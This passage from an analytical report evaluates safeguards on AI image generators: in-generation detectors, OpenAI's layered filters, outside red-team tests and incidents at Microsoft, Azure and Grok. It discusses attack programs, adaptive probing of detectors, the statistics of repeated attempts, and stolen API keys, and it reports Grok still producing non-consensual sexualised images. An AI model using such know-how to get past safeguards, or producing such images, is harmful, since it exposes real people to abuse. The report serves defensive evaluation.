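2. For each channel in the layer, it computes the mean of D over the whole picture and the root mean square, which measures how large the values are regardless of sign.
3. It compresses the results from all three steps into a list of 128 numbers, v, and computes a risk score, s = w · v + b.
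4. After step 15, it compares the score with those of 200 acceptable requests and stops the generation if fewer than 15 of them scored as high.

The mean and the root mean square complement each other. If a channel has the value 2 in one half of the picture and −2 in the other, its mean is 0, the same as for a channel that is 0 everywhere, but its root mean square is 2. At a 5% false-positive rate, CSTI caught 86% of unsafe requests using only the mean, 83% using only the root mean square, and 94.5% using both.

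Each detector trains on only 144 examples of a forbidden subject, such as nudity, and 256 harmless ones, with no attack prompts. More complicated classifiers did worse on average than the simple linear score. The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of classifier. For violence on the Z-Image generator, recall rose from 42% with the first layer to 96% with a middle one.

The main test covers five generators and eight collections of nudity or violence prompts, several of them made by attack programs. To compare detectors fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of 300 harmless prompts. They then averaged the recall over the collections, giving nudity and violence equal weight:

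| Detector | What it reads | SD 1.4 | SD 1.5 | SDXL | SD 3.5 Medium | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardT2I | Prompt | 40.0% | 39.9% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 40.3% |
| Latent Guard | Prompt | 40.3% | 40.3% | 42.0% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| IGD | Predicted noise | 90.8% | 87.1% | 83.8% | 75.9% | 79.8% |
| Wukong | Network features | 84.2% | 86.9% | 80.0% | 77.6% | 76.2% |
| CSTI | Difference in activations | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 95.8% |

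CSTI had the highest recall in 37 of the 40 combinations of generator and collection. Its advantage was largest on the two newest generators, which use Transformers. IGD and Wukong were designed for older generators, and the CSTI researchers had to adapt some of the competing methods, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. CSTI's recall also varied between collections. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it caught 78% of the prompts in the MMA-Diffusion attack collection and all of those in another.

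Waiting until step 15 takes some extra computation but makes the verdict more accurate. At step 5 alone, CSTI caught 88% of nudity requests and 85% of violent ones. Stopping after step 15 reduced the time spent on an intercepted request by 61% to 72%, depending on the generator. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the time fell from 21.2 seconds to 8.2.

### How far ahead of prompt filters the detectors are

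In-generation detectors usually beat prompt filters in these studies, but the size of their lead depends heavily on how the researchers built the test. IGD and Wukong both faced prompts from three attack programs, and both studies included OpenAI's moderation tool as a prompt filter. The AUC of the same tool differed greatly between them:

| Attack program | OpenAI tool, IGD study | IGD | OpenAI tool, Wukong study | Wukong |
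|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

In the IGD study, a detector had to distinguish attack prompts from harmless photo captions. The OpenAI tool generally scored attacks higher than captions, but at its usual threshold it missed many attacks. In the Wukong study, Liu and colleagues generated a picture from each attack prompt and labelled the prompt by what the picture showed, so a detector had to distinguish attacks that worked from attacks that failed. This is very hard for a prompt filter, because an attack's success depends partly on the generator and its random starting noise.

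The more relevant test depends on the operator's aim. An operator that wants to reject every attempt at a forbidden picture can treat a failed attack as a correct detection, as CSTI does. An operator that cares only about the pictures it releases would want the stricter labels of the Wukong study.

Results for GuardT2I disagree even more. In the IGD study, GuardT2I caught 95% of prompts from an attack called P4D while wrongly flagging 4.5% of harmless captions. In the CSTI study, with the same generator and a prompt collection of the same name, it caught only 47% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The two groups may have used different attack prompts, harmless prompts or software settings. Until an outside group runs all the detectors on the same data, the exact differences between the detectors' scores are of little use.

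There is still good reason to expect some advantage from checking during generation. A disguised prompt has to make the generator draw the forbidden picture, and three detectors that read different parts of the generator's internal states all picked up signs of this.

### What a 5% false-positive rate means in practice

A false-positive rate of 5% is useful for comparing detectors, but a live service with that rate would block 50,000 of every million acceptable requests. If the errors were independent, a user who made 20 acceptable requests would have a 64% chance of having at least one blocked.

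The test used only 300 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. The sample is too small to show how well CSTI works at a rate of 0.1%.

CSTI's method for choosing a threshold in advance is meant to keep the rate at or below 7.5% on average. This guarantee holds only if the 200 requests used to set the threshold resemble those the detector will receive later. In the tests, the full version averaged 4.2%, but versions that used a single step averaged between 10.4% and 15.9%. The 200 requests therefore probably weren't representative enough, and a live service would face the same problem whenever its users' interests changed.

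Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones are a harder test. CSTI's researchers used 1,600 prompts of this kind from a collection called OVERT, after adapting the trainable detectors with 200 others:

| Detector | False positives, SD 1.4 | False positives, SD 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| CSTI | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| IGD | 15.8% | 16.2% |
| Wukong | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| GuardT2I | 32.5% | 26.1% |

CSTI again did well, but the researchers don't report how many unsafe requests each detector caught at these thresholds.

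False positives also weaken the argument about saving computation. Suppose one request in 1,000 is forbidden, and CSTI catches 92% of those and saves 61% of the work on each. Out of a million requests, it stops about 920 forbidden ones and saves the work of roughly 560 full generations, or 0.06% of the total. Blocking 50,000 acceptable requests would save far more, but the service should have delivered those images, and many users would try again. Early stopping saves meaningful computation only when forbidden requests are common, such as during an automated attack.

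A service could use an early flag more cautiously, by withholding the previews, finishing the picture and using the output filter to decide whether to release it. A user whose request was wrongly flagged would lose only the previews. The service would no longer save computation by stopping early, but it could show previews to about 95% of ordinary users and withhold them in most of the risky cases. It would still show previews of the forbidden pictures that the detector missed.

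The output filter is still necessary because the generator runs another 35 steps after CSTI's check. FlowGuard can check several steps and act on the highest score, but this produces more false positives.

### Attackers, generators and services outside the tests

The attack collections in these studies contain ready-made prompts designed to defeat other safeguards. An attacker who knew about an in-generation detector would look for prompts that produce a forbidden picture while keeping the detector's score low. The tests of IGD and CSTI don't include such an attacker, and neither do the published attack results for Wukong. FlowGuard's tests use no attack collections, and *InGuard* names robustness to adversarial rewriting as future work.

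Conventional classifiers, which check finished images, failed almost completely when noise designed to mislead them was added to the images. Detectors that check an image during generation might be harder to fool, because the attacker can change only the prompt, which must still produce the forbidden picture. But anyone who downloads a generator and its detector can privately test as many prompts as they like, and could then try the successful ones on a service that uses the same pair.

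All five methods were built for generators that use diffusion or flow matching. An autoregressive generator has no predicted noise and no noisy latent to clean up. A detector could read the image tokens produced so far, but if the generator works from top to bottom, the forbidden part may not exist until near the end. CSTI also needs the unprompted run that classifier-free guidance provides. If a generator skips that run to save time, the operator would have to add it back for the steps that CSTI checks, losing some of the time saved.

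The reported results come from openly available generators, not from live services. Companies can apply these methods to their own closed models because they can access the internal states, but developers who use a model through an API cannot. Maintenance would also take work. CSTI needs a separate detector for each combination of generator and forbidden subject, so a company with five generators and ten subjects would have to train and calibrate 50 detectors. FlowGuard needs only a new linear decoder for each generator, but its recall was about 65% on two unfamiliar generators, so an operator would probably often have to retrain the shared classifier as well.

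## How much a stack of filters stops

A service runs several filters on each request, and a forbidden picture gets through only if all of them miss it. Testing each filter separately does not show how often that happens, because the filters may miss the same pictures or different ones. OpenAI has tested its whole stack with several generations of image models, and outside groups have tested some of the same models.

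### What chat refusals added in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI tested GPT‑4o's image generator with and without refusals by the chat model. The prompt and output filters ran both times. The version without refusals roughly resembles what a developer gets by calling an image model directly.

OpenAI tested the system with three sets of requests. It built the first, an automated test, from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get past the safeguards. The second consisted of thousands of synthetic conversations, and the third of written prompts meant to reflect real use. The safety score is the share of cases in which the system did not produce a forbidden picture. The permissiveness score is the share of permitted requests that it did not refuse.

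| Test set | Chat refusals | Safety score | Permissiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Off | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Outside testers | On | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | Off | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Synthetic conversations | On | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Real-use prompts | Off | 0.929 | 0.996 |
| Real-use prompts | On | 0.932 | 0.993 |

On the outside testers' requests, chat refusals reduced unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. For every 1,000 forbidden and 1,000 permitted requests of this kind, the chat model would prevent 16 forbidden pictures and refuse 85 more permitted requests. Ordinary users would notice much less of this, since each error rate changed by only 3 per 1,000 on the real-use prompts.

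Unsafe results were most common on the real-use prompts, at about 7%. OpenAI chose these prompts from its safety categories, so the figure does not mean that 7% of everyday pictures broke the rules. OpenAI does not explain why the system did worse on them than on deliberate attacks.

The trade-off also varied by subject. For violent, abusive or hateful pictures in the outside testers' set, chat refusals cut unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8%, while wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic pictures, unsafe results fell only from 2.9% to 2.1%, and wrongful refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%.

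OpenAI also designed one classifier in the stack to accept more false positives in exchange for fewer misses. At launch, the company banned edits to realistic photographs of children, so it needed to recognise children in uploads. The classifier found 97% of them, but 20% of the images it labelled as realistic children were something else. It treated borderline cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit their own photographs.

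### How the layers overlapped in Images 2.0

The April 2026 card for Images 2.0 is more useful for studying the stack, because OpenAI counted what each layer would have caught on its own. It generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader then judged each image ten times, and by consensus 685 of them violated policy. The image layer caught 598 of these and the prompt layer 529. Together they caught 658, which is enough to work out the overlap:

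| | Prompt layer caught it | Prompt layer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image layer missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The two layers had a combined recall of 96.1%, and the 27 images they both missed were 0.87% of all images generated. OpenAI also reports a "safe output" rate of 99.1%, but this includes the 2,427 images that did not violate policy. Easier prompts would raise that rate even if the filters stayed the same, so recall is the better measure of the filters.

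OpenAI ran the same prompts in thinking mode, in which the system reasons before it draws and tries to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. This mode produced so few violating images at first that OpenAI repeated prompts until it had 6,944 images. Of these, 464 (6.7%) violated policy, compared with 22.0% in standard mode.

However, the filters were much worse at catching the violating images that thinking mode produced. The image layer caught 357, the prompt layer 222, and the two together 406, for a combined recall of 87.5%. The remaining 58 would have reached a user. They made up 0.84% of all images, almost the same share as in standard mode, even though thinking mode produced about 70% fewer violating images per attempt.

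A likely reason is that the model redirected the obvious requests, which the filters would have caught anyway. The prompt layer's recall fell the most, from 77.2% to 47.8%, which fits this explanation, but OpenAI did not test it. Thinking mode may also produce more elaborate pictures that are harder to judge.

### Whether the layers fail together

If two layers fail independently, the expected number of joint misses is

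E = m₁ × m₂ / N

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of images each layer misses and N is the number of violating images. In standard mode, this gives 87 × 156 / 685, or about 20, and the actual number was 27. In thinking mode, it gives 107 × 242 / 464, or about 56, and the actual number was 58.

The standard-mode result suggests a modest overlap in what the two layers miss. The prompt layer missed 31% of the images that the image layer missed, but only 22% of those that the image layer caught. Chance would produce a difference this large roughly 5% to 7% of the time, depending on the statistical test, so the evidence is weak. The difference in thinking mode could easily be due to chance.

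Even a real overlap would not necessarily mean the two layers make the same kind of mistake. Suppose there are 100 violating images on each of two subjects, and each layer misses 5 on the first subject and 25 on the second. If the layers are independent within each subject, they should jointly miss 0.25 + 6.25 = 6.5 images. Applying the formula to all 200 images together gives only 4.5, because it doesn't account for both layers being weaker on the same subject. OpenAI does not break down the layer counts for Images 2.0 by subject, so differences between subjects could explain the seven extra misses.

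The filters overlap far more with the model's own attempts to avoid forbidden content. If they had caught the same share of violating images in thinking mode as in standard mode, about 18 would have escaped instead of 58. Multiplying the model's failure rate (6.7%) by the filters' failure rate (3.9%) gives an expected final failure rate of 0.26%, less than a third of the measured rate.

The value of another layer therefore depends on its recall on the images the existing layers miss. Suppose an operator adds a third layer with an average recall of 80% to the standard-mode stack. If its errors are independent of the other layers' errors, it catches about 22 of the remaining 27 images. If those images are unusually hard and its recall on them is only 30%, it catches 8. It wrongly flags the same number of acceptable images in both cases, so overlap with the existing layers reduces a new layer's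 benefit without reducing its false alarms.

Prompt and output filters complement each other reasonably well because prompt filters check the request and output filters check the image. A second output filter trained on similar data would probably add less, even if it performed well on its own.

### Images 2.5 and the changing baseline

In September 2026, OpenAI compared the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and the faster Flare, with Images 2.0 on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Sunburst's stack let through a forbidden picture for 1.09% of the prompts, Flare's for 1.41%, and Images 2.0's for 1.64%. Neither newer model's difference from Images 2.0 was statistically significant.

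The share of prompts that ended in a safe picture rose from 75.2% with Images 2.0 to 77.0% with Sunburst and 79.4% with Flare, while the share that were blocked fell.

The results for Sunburst vary widely by policy area. The last column gives the pictures shown as a share of all prompts that ended in either a block or a forbidden picture:

| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Share not blocked |
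|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6.4% |

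The last column shows only roughly how often the filters fail. Some blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures, so the filters may have missed a larger share of the forbidden ones than the column suggests. Even so, the rates for sexual content and wrongdoing differ sharply. Most wrongdoing prompts led to safe pictures, but the stack failed on about one in five of the rest. This fits the earlier tests, in which output filters often missed pictures whose harm lay in instructions or forged records.

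Some of these percentages are based on very few pictures. OpenAI does not say how many prompts it used, but the sexual-content results of 0.52% for Sunburst, 1.04% for Flare and 2.07% for Images 2.0 correspond to 1, 2 and 4 pictures out of 193. The extremism results are consistent with as few as 39 prompts. If the set was that small, a stack that fails 7% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of showing no failures.

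OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which compares two models on the same prompts and counts only the prompts where their results differ. With fewer than six such prompts, the result cannot be significant at the usual 5% level, even if they all favor the same model. A comparison of four failures with one has at most five such prompts, so it could not be significant even if the newer model was much safer.

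The 1.64% figure for Images 2.0 is almost twice the 0.87% that follows from the April card, but this does not show that the old model became less safe. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same prompts, grader or safeguard settings both times, or whether the September baseline ran in standard or thinking mode. It also measured different outcomes. In April, it generated the pictures and calculated what each layer would have caught, while in September it counted blocked prompts that produced no picture.

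The side-by-side test suggests that Images 2.5 was slightly safer, even though comparing April's 0.87% with Sunburst's 1.09% would suggest the opposite. The 2025 scores are also a poor baseline for a trend, because OpenAI has moved towards judging how harmful the resulting picture would be instead of matching it to a list of categories.

### Images 2.6 and moving pictures

OpenAI repeated the comparison for Images 2.6 in November 2026. According to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), an Arabic news report on the release, OpenAI used 3,077 difficult prompts. The safeguards failed to block forbidden pictures in 1.72% of cases for the new Sunburst and 2.14% for the new Flare, or about 53 and 66 pictures.

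OpenAI found no significant overall difference between these rates and those of the older models in the same comparison, although these rates are more than 50% higher than the earlier ones for Images 2.5. If the older models had repeated their September scores, a rise of this size on 3,077 prompts would probably have been significant, so the new test was probably harder or graded more strictly.

Images 2.6 can also make animated GIFs, which a test of single pictures does not cover. Arab 48 reports OpenAI's warning that a violation can come from the movement or order of the frames even if every frame is acceptable. A filter that checks each frame separately could therefore miss it. OpenAI has added controls for GIFs, some stricter than those for still pictures, but says violations involving movement remain difficult to detect.

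### Outside tests of OpenAI and Google models

White Circle, a company that specialises in AI security, tested whether an automated attack could make image models produce nudity. Its program searches for general strategies that work repeatedly, instead of adjusting one request at a time. An attack counted as successful if at least one of three pictures broke the nudity rules, according to EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*. The second column below gives the reported rates. The third is an estimate of the rate per picture, assuming that the three attempts were independent:

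| Model | Successful attacks | Estimated rate per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Google Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Google Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% | 7.4% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 13.3% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% | 2.7% |

If all three pictures always had the same result, the rate per picture would equal the rate in the second column, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

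The newer model did worse than its predecessor at both companies. But in OpenAI's own sexual-content tests, Flare let through half as many forbidden pictures as Images 2.0, though the difference was apparently two pictures against four. OpenAI also used a fixed set of prompts, while White Circle looked for strategies that work, and a stack can do better on known prompts while remaining vulnerable to new ones. White Circle's study does not establish whether the generators or the moderation caused the higher rates.

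The headline of Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) could mislead readers about current products, since 13% matches the rate for DALL·E 3, a much older model. The article quotes White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, who objects that the laboratories evaluate their own safety and set their own standards. White Circle has a commercial interest in finding weak safeguards, as OpenAI and Google do in reporting strong ones. White Circle plans to release its attack code so that developers can repeat the tests, which would also let others check its results.

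Other outside results are even harder to compare with OpenAI's. On the public benchmark T2ISafety, *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 did so 40% of the time. Both did particularly poorly on violent and disturbing content.

Google's 48% failure rate is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, which is dozens of times lower. OpenAI measures violations of its own policy, which generally allows violence in art and fiction, whereas the benchmark applies one definition of safety to every company. Comparing Nano Banana Pro with Seedream on the same benchmark is more informative. *A Safety Report* attributes Nano Banana Pro's higher score to how it changes prompts to make the pictures safer. Seedream relied more on blocking, and the pictures that got past its filters tended to be highly toxic or disturbing.

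Black Forest Labs (2026), which develops the Flux image models, had an outside firm, Cinder, test its models before, during and after further training. Cinder ran the same evaluation on leading open-weight models from other companies. The comparison helps the developer estimate how much risk a release adds to what is already available.

### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

Sunburst 2.5's measured rate, *p*, is 1.09%. The chance of at least one forbidden picture is therefore 10% after 10 attempts and 67% after 100, using the earlier formula for *n* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At six seconds per picture, OpenAI's stated minimum for its fastest model, 100 attempts in a row would take ten minutes.

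But 1.09% is an average over many different prompts, and the chance for one prompt could be far higher or lower. In the following invented examples, the average failure rate is always 1%, and an attacker picks one prompt at random and keeps repeating it:

| How failures are distributed | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
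| One prompt in ten works 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| One prompt in 100 always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The formula is correct only in the first row. Whenever prompts differ in their chance of success, it overstates the average benefit of repeating a prompt, because repetition rarely helps with prompts that almost never work.

This helps the operator little, since an attacker can change the prompt. In the last row, someone who tries 100 different prompts drawn at random from a large collection again has a 63% chance of finding one that works. That prompt then works every time, and the attacker can share it. A service with an average failure rate of 1% could therefore fail rarely and unpredictably, or fail every time on a few prompts.

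OpenAI could have distinguished between these possibilities when it repeated prompts in thinking mode. It ran each prompt a little over twice on average but does not report how many prompts produced the 58 pictures that got past the filters. They might have come from 58 prompts or roughly half as many. It would be useful to report how often each prompt succeeded over, say, 20 attempts.

Multiplying the failure rates by OpenAI's 4 billion pictures a week would also overstate how many forbidden pictures get through, because nearly all users make ordinary requests. OpenAI warns that its test prompts do not represent normal traffic. If one request in 10,000 resembled them, that would be 400,000 requests a week, and at a failure rate of 1.09%, about 4,400 forbidden pictures would get through. The actual number depends on how common such requests are, which OpenAI does not say.

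### What developers' own tests leave out

OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the policy, built the filters and ran the grader. Its staff know the system better than any outsider and can record each layer's decision, which outside testers cannot see. But the company chooses which results to publish, and outsiders cannot check the labels.

A consensus of ten judgments makes the April grades less sensitive to random errors, but not to mistakes the grader makes every time. This matters most for pictures that neither the grader nor the filters recognise as violating, because the test counts them as safe. If the standard-mode test contained 30 such pictures, the number of violating images would be 715 instead of 685, recall would fall from 96.1% to 92.0%, and the violating images that escaped would rise from 0.87% to 1.83% of all generated images. If the grader was instead too strict, some of the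 27 misses were not real failures. OpenAI acknowledges that automated labels may contain errors, but it does not publish a comparison with human reviewers for these tests. White Circle calibrated its grading criteria against human judgments.

The 2026 cards also have no equivalent of the 2025 permissiveness score. In the April results, an acceptable picture counts as a safe output whether or not the filters would have blocked it. The September results put every prompt into one of three categories (safe picture, blocked, or forbidden picture shown), with no separate category for wrongful blocks. A stack that blocked everything would get a perfect score for forbidden pictures shown, so readers cannot tell from the figures whether OpenAI achieved its low failure rates by refusing more harmless requests.

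For the biological safety policy, OpenAI tested its monitor on 772 images in this risk category and reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text-based systems. The card includes neither rate, so readers cannot tell how many dangerous diagrams the monitor missed.

None of these tests measures what users see before the filters reach a decision. The 2.5 card from OpenAI defines a blocked result as one where no image is shown, but it reports no release times and no separate results for previews. If a service showed a preview for ten seconds and then blocked the finished picture, a test of only the final result would count this as a success.

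Measuring the exposure window would require a different test. The tester would request previews and record when each copy first became readable, when the verdict arrived and when the service removed the last copy it could reach. The results would include the share of forbidden requests with any exposure, the average window and the longest windows.

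## How companies and governments have responded to attacks

The public usually learns that a filter has failed when the pictures start to spread. The service can then repair the filter, block the people involved and help others find the copies, but it cannot undo the first release. Three cases between 2024 and 2026 exposed weaknesses in different places: a consumer app's filters, the keys to a cloud service, and a chatbot that posts its pictures on a social network.

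### Microsoft Designer

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift spread on X. The news site 404 Media linked them to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, a consumer image tool that ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3.

Microsoft said it could not reproduce the pictures and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content. It strengthened its prompt filter anyway, and 404 Media reported that workarounds known to the group had stopped working. If Designer did make the pictures, its output filter must also have failed to block them, and a stricter prompt filter would not fix that.

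In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about violent and sexual pictures from the company's image generator. Microsoft then blocked several of the prompts he had cited, but CNBC soon found that other prompts still produced violent scenes. The change addressed specific wordings more than the content of the pictures.

### Stolen keys to Azure's image service

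In the second case, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It alleged that they had used API keys stolen from paying customers to access the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. An API key identifies a customer's program much as a password identifies a person. Microsoft also alleged that the defendants had sold others the means to make forbidden pictures.

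The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft also revoked the group's access and said it had added safeguards, but did not describe them in detail. In February 2025, it named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said the network's pictures included intimate images of celebrities made without their consent.

Microsoft told the court that it didn't know exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys, so revoking them may not have stopped the defendants from getting more. The lawsuit targeted the suppliers, and stopping a supplier can cut off many users at once. The seized website also gave investigators evidence that a filter could not have provided. Microsoft's announcements gave outsiders no way to test the new safeguards.

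### Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. The social network X had embedded a version of Grok, which gave the chatbot's image tools a much larger audience, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* by the law firm CMS. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes reports that emerged in late 2025 of people using Grok to "undress" photographs of real women and children.

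The Grok account on X posted the pictures it made, so a forbidden picture could reach the public without the user posting it. This also made the abuse unusually visible to outsiders. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* cites a study by the research group AI Forensics that drew on 50,000 posts mentioning the chatbot. Researchers could not have collected such a sample from a service that shows pictures only to the person who requested them.

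Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) noted that X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. X's promise may have been narrower, since IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X said Grok would stop undressing real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal. A restriction based on the user's location gives limited protection to the person in the photograph, because someone in another country can make the picture and send it anywhere.

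CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* says Reuters tested Grok and found that it still generated sexualised images of people on request, even when users said the subjects had not consented. No filter could have detected the lack of consent from the pixels, but that doesn't explain the failure, because the users had told Grok about it.

By October 2026, SpaceXAI had also stopped UK users of the separate Grok app from viewing, generating or sharing pornography. Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. In its October update, Ofcom said it had examined X's risk assessment, its tools for reporting illegal content and its decisions on those reports. None of this establishes whether Grok's filters misjudged the pictures or X had never configured them to block such edits. The investigation also found that accounts without a verified adult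 user could sometimes see age-restricted pornography, a separate fault that X has since corrected.

| Case | Apparent weakness | Main change | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Designer | Filters allowed explicit pictures, if Designer made them | Stronger prompt filter | Known workarounds stopped, but CNBC later got violent pictures with new wording |
| Azure | Stolen customer keys | Revoked access, lawsuit, undisclosed safeguards | No result in Microsoft's announcements |
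| Grok | Edits of real people allowed or missed | Limits on undressing people, then on pornography in the UK | Reuters still obtained sexualised pictures |

### Why the public record says little about the time gap

Public accounts attribute these cases to misjudged or permitted requests and to stolen keys. None describes anyone reading an image before the output filter had finished. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because they would leave few public traces.

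A person who saves a preview before it is checked has an ordinary image file. If it later appears online, people can't tell from the image whether the service approved it, missed it or blocked it seconds after it was saved. The victim and the platform where it appears will probably assume that the filter missed it. The operator may not know either if it records only the final decision, because the record would show that the image was correctly blocked.

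Companies also have less reason to announce such a fault in a hosted service than in software that customers install. When Anthropic corrected the sequence error in Claude Code described earlier, users on old versions needed to update. The operator of an image service can change the order of its checks on its own servers without any action from customers. If releasing output before the checks finish is a documented option, as with Microsoft's asynchronous text filter, a company may not regard it as a fault.

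An operator can check its own service for pictures that were blocked only after a customer's program had received a preview or fetched a file. This requires recording the time of each release and each verdict.

### Stopping the next request

Monitoring and suspensions affect only what a user does next. They work best when the provider can connect requests from the same person, which is difficult when a developer's app sends thousands of people's requests through one account.

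*OpenAI's Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends attaching a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a fixed code for each user, made by hashing an email address or username so that OpenAI does not receive the original. Suppose an app makes 100,000 image requests a day, and one user makes 50 forbidden ones. Identifiers let OpenAI see that all 50 came from one person, rather than only that 0.05% of the app's requests were forbidden. The developer can then remove that person without the whole app losing access.

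OpenAI said in 2025 that it banned anyone who tried to generate or upload child sexual abuse material and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for these reports. If the attempt came through another company's app, OpenAI notified the developer, and it banned developers who failed to deal with a persistent problem. It also looked for banned people returning with new accounts.

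In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a milder response to ChatGPT users who seek child sexual abuse material. Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026) describes a warning that sexualising children causes harm even when the material is artificial, an offer of specialist support, and a 24-hour suspension. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities. The new measures seem to conflict with the 2025 policy, under which one attempt to generate such material led to a ban and a report, because Business Standard says they cover attempts to "access or generate" it. OpenAI may be reserving the 24-hour suspension for less clear or less serious cases, but users can't tell from these descriptions which cases qualify.

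The pause covers personal accounts on the web and on phones, and people who use ChatGPT without signing in. Neither the warning nor the pause yet covers the business, education and healthcare versions, voice mode, Codex or the desktop apps, though other filters may still apply there. Joel Scanlan, an academic at the University of Tasmania, independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages, but Infobae doesn't report the result. It is unclear whether a warning discourages people or sends them to a model without one.

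### Finding child sexual abuse material

Services look for this material with hash matching and classifiers, which have different limits. A *perceptual* hash, unlike a cryptographic one, stays similar when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so a service can still recognise a known image. OpenAI points out that a developer needs both the matching software and a list of known hashes, and some suppliers provide only one.

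Hash matching can stop a newly generated picture only after someone has found it, confirmed what it is and added its hash to a list, such as the one NCMEC keeps for AI-generated material. For an image generator, the method is therefore more useful on uploads, where it can block a known picture before anyone edits it.

*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build classifiers that detect child abuse in previously unseen images. A developer can train a classifier on confirmed abuse images, with help from an organisation that lawfully holds them. Or it can combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age, which avoids handling illegal material but can miss abuse images that hide the child's face or contain no explicit nudity.

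In April 2026, François and colleagues wrote that fewer than five commercial classifiers for new material existed, and that buyers often could not find out which method a product used, let alone its error rates. A safety team needs those rates to choose a threshold and decide how many human reviewers it needs.

OpenAI's new classifier belongs to the first type. The company trained and evaluated it with NCMEC's help. Its model card, published on 16 November 2026, covers the training data, the evaluation and known limitations (OpenAI, 2026). The classifier has a separate signal for material that may be AI-generated.

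The most troubling result in the card is that the main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). In this test, it missed 38.7% of the images of Black children, 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups.

A service could lower its flagging threshold for every picture, but this would produce more false positives. More representative training data might help without that effect. Rodriguez and colleagues also criticise the use of US racial categories, which are a poor measure of what people look like, and note that other developers publish no comparable figures. OpenAI's classifier may be worse than its competitors' on this point, or it may be the only one whose weakness is public.

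Two early customers, both partners in the launch, reported some encouraging results from testing the classifier. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts AI models, confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence alerts were new abuse material. SafetyKit, a moderation company, said the classifier detected 90% of drawings and animations that sexualised children. These figures don't include how much abuse the classifier missed at fal or how many harmless drawings it flagged at SafetyKit.

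More than a quarter of fal's most confident alerts were not confirmed as new abuse material. Some of these may have shown known material or borderline cases, but acting on every alert automatically would be reckless. OpenAI's conditions of access reflect this by requiring an organisation to have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on the launch, makes Coop, a free tool for doing both. ROOST's founding president, Camille François, co-wrote the article praising the model card, so that praise is not wholly independent.

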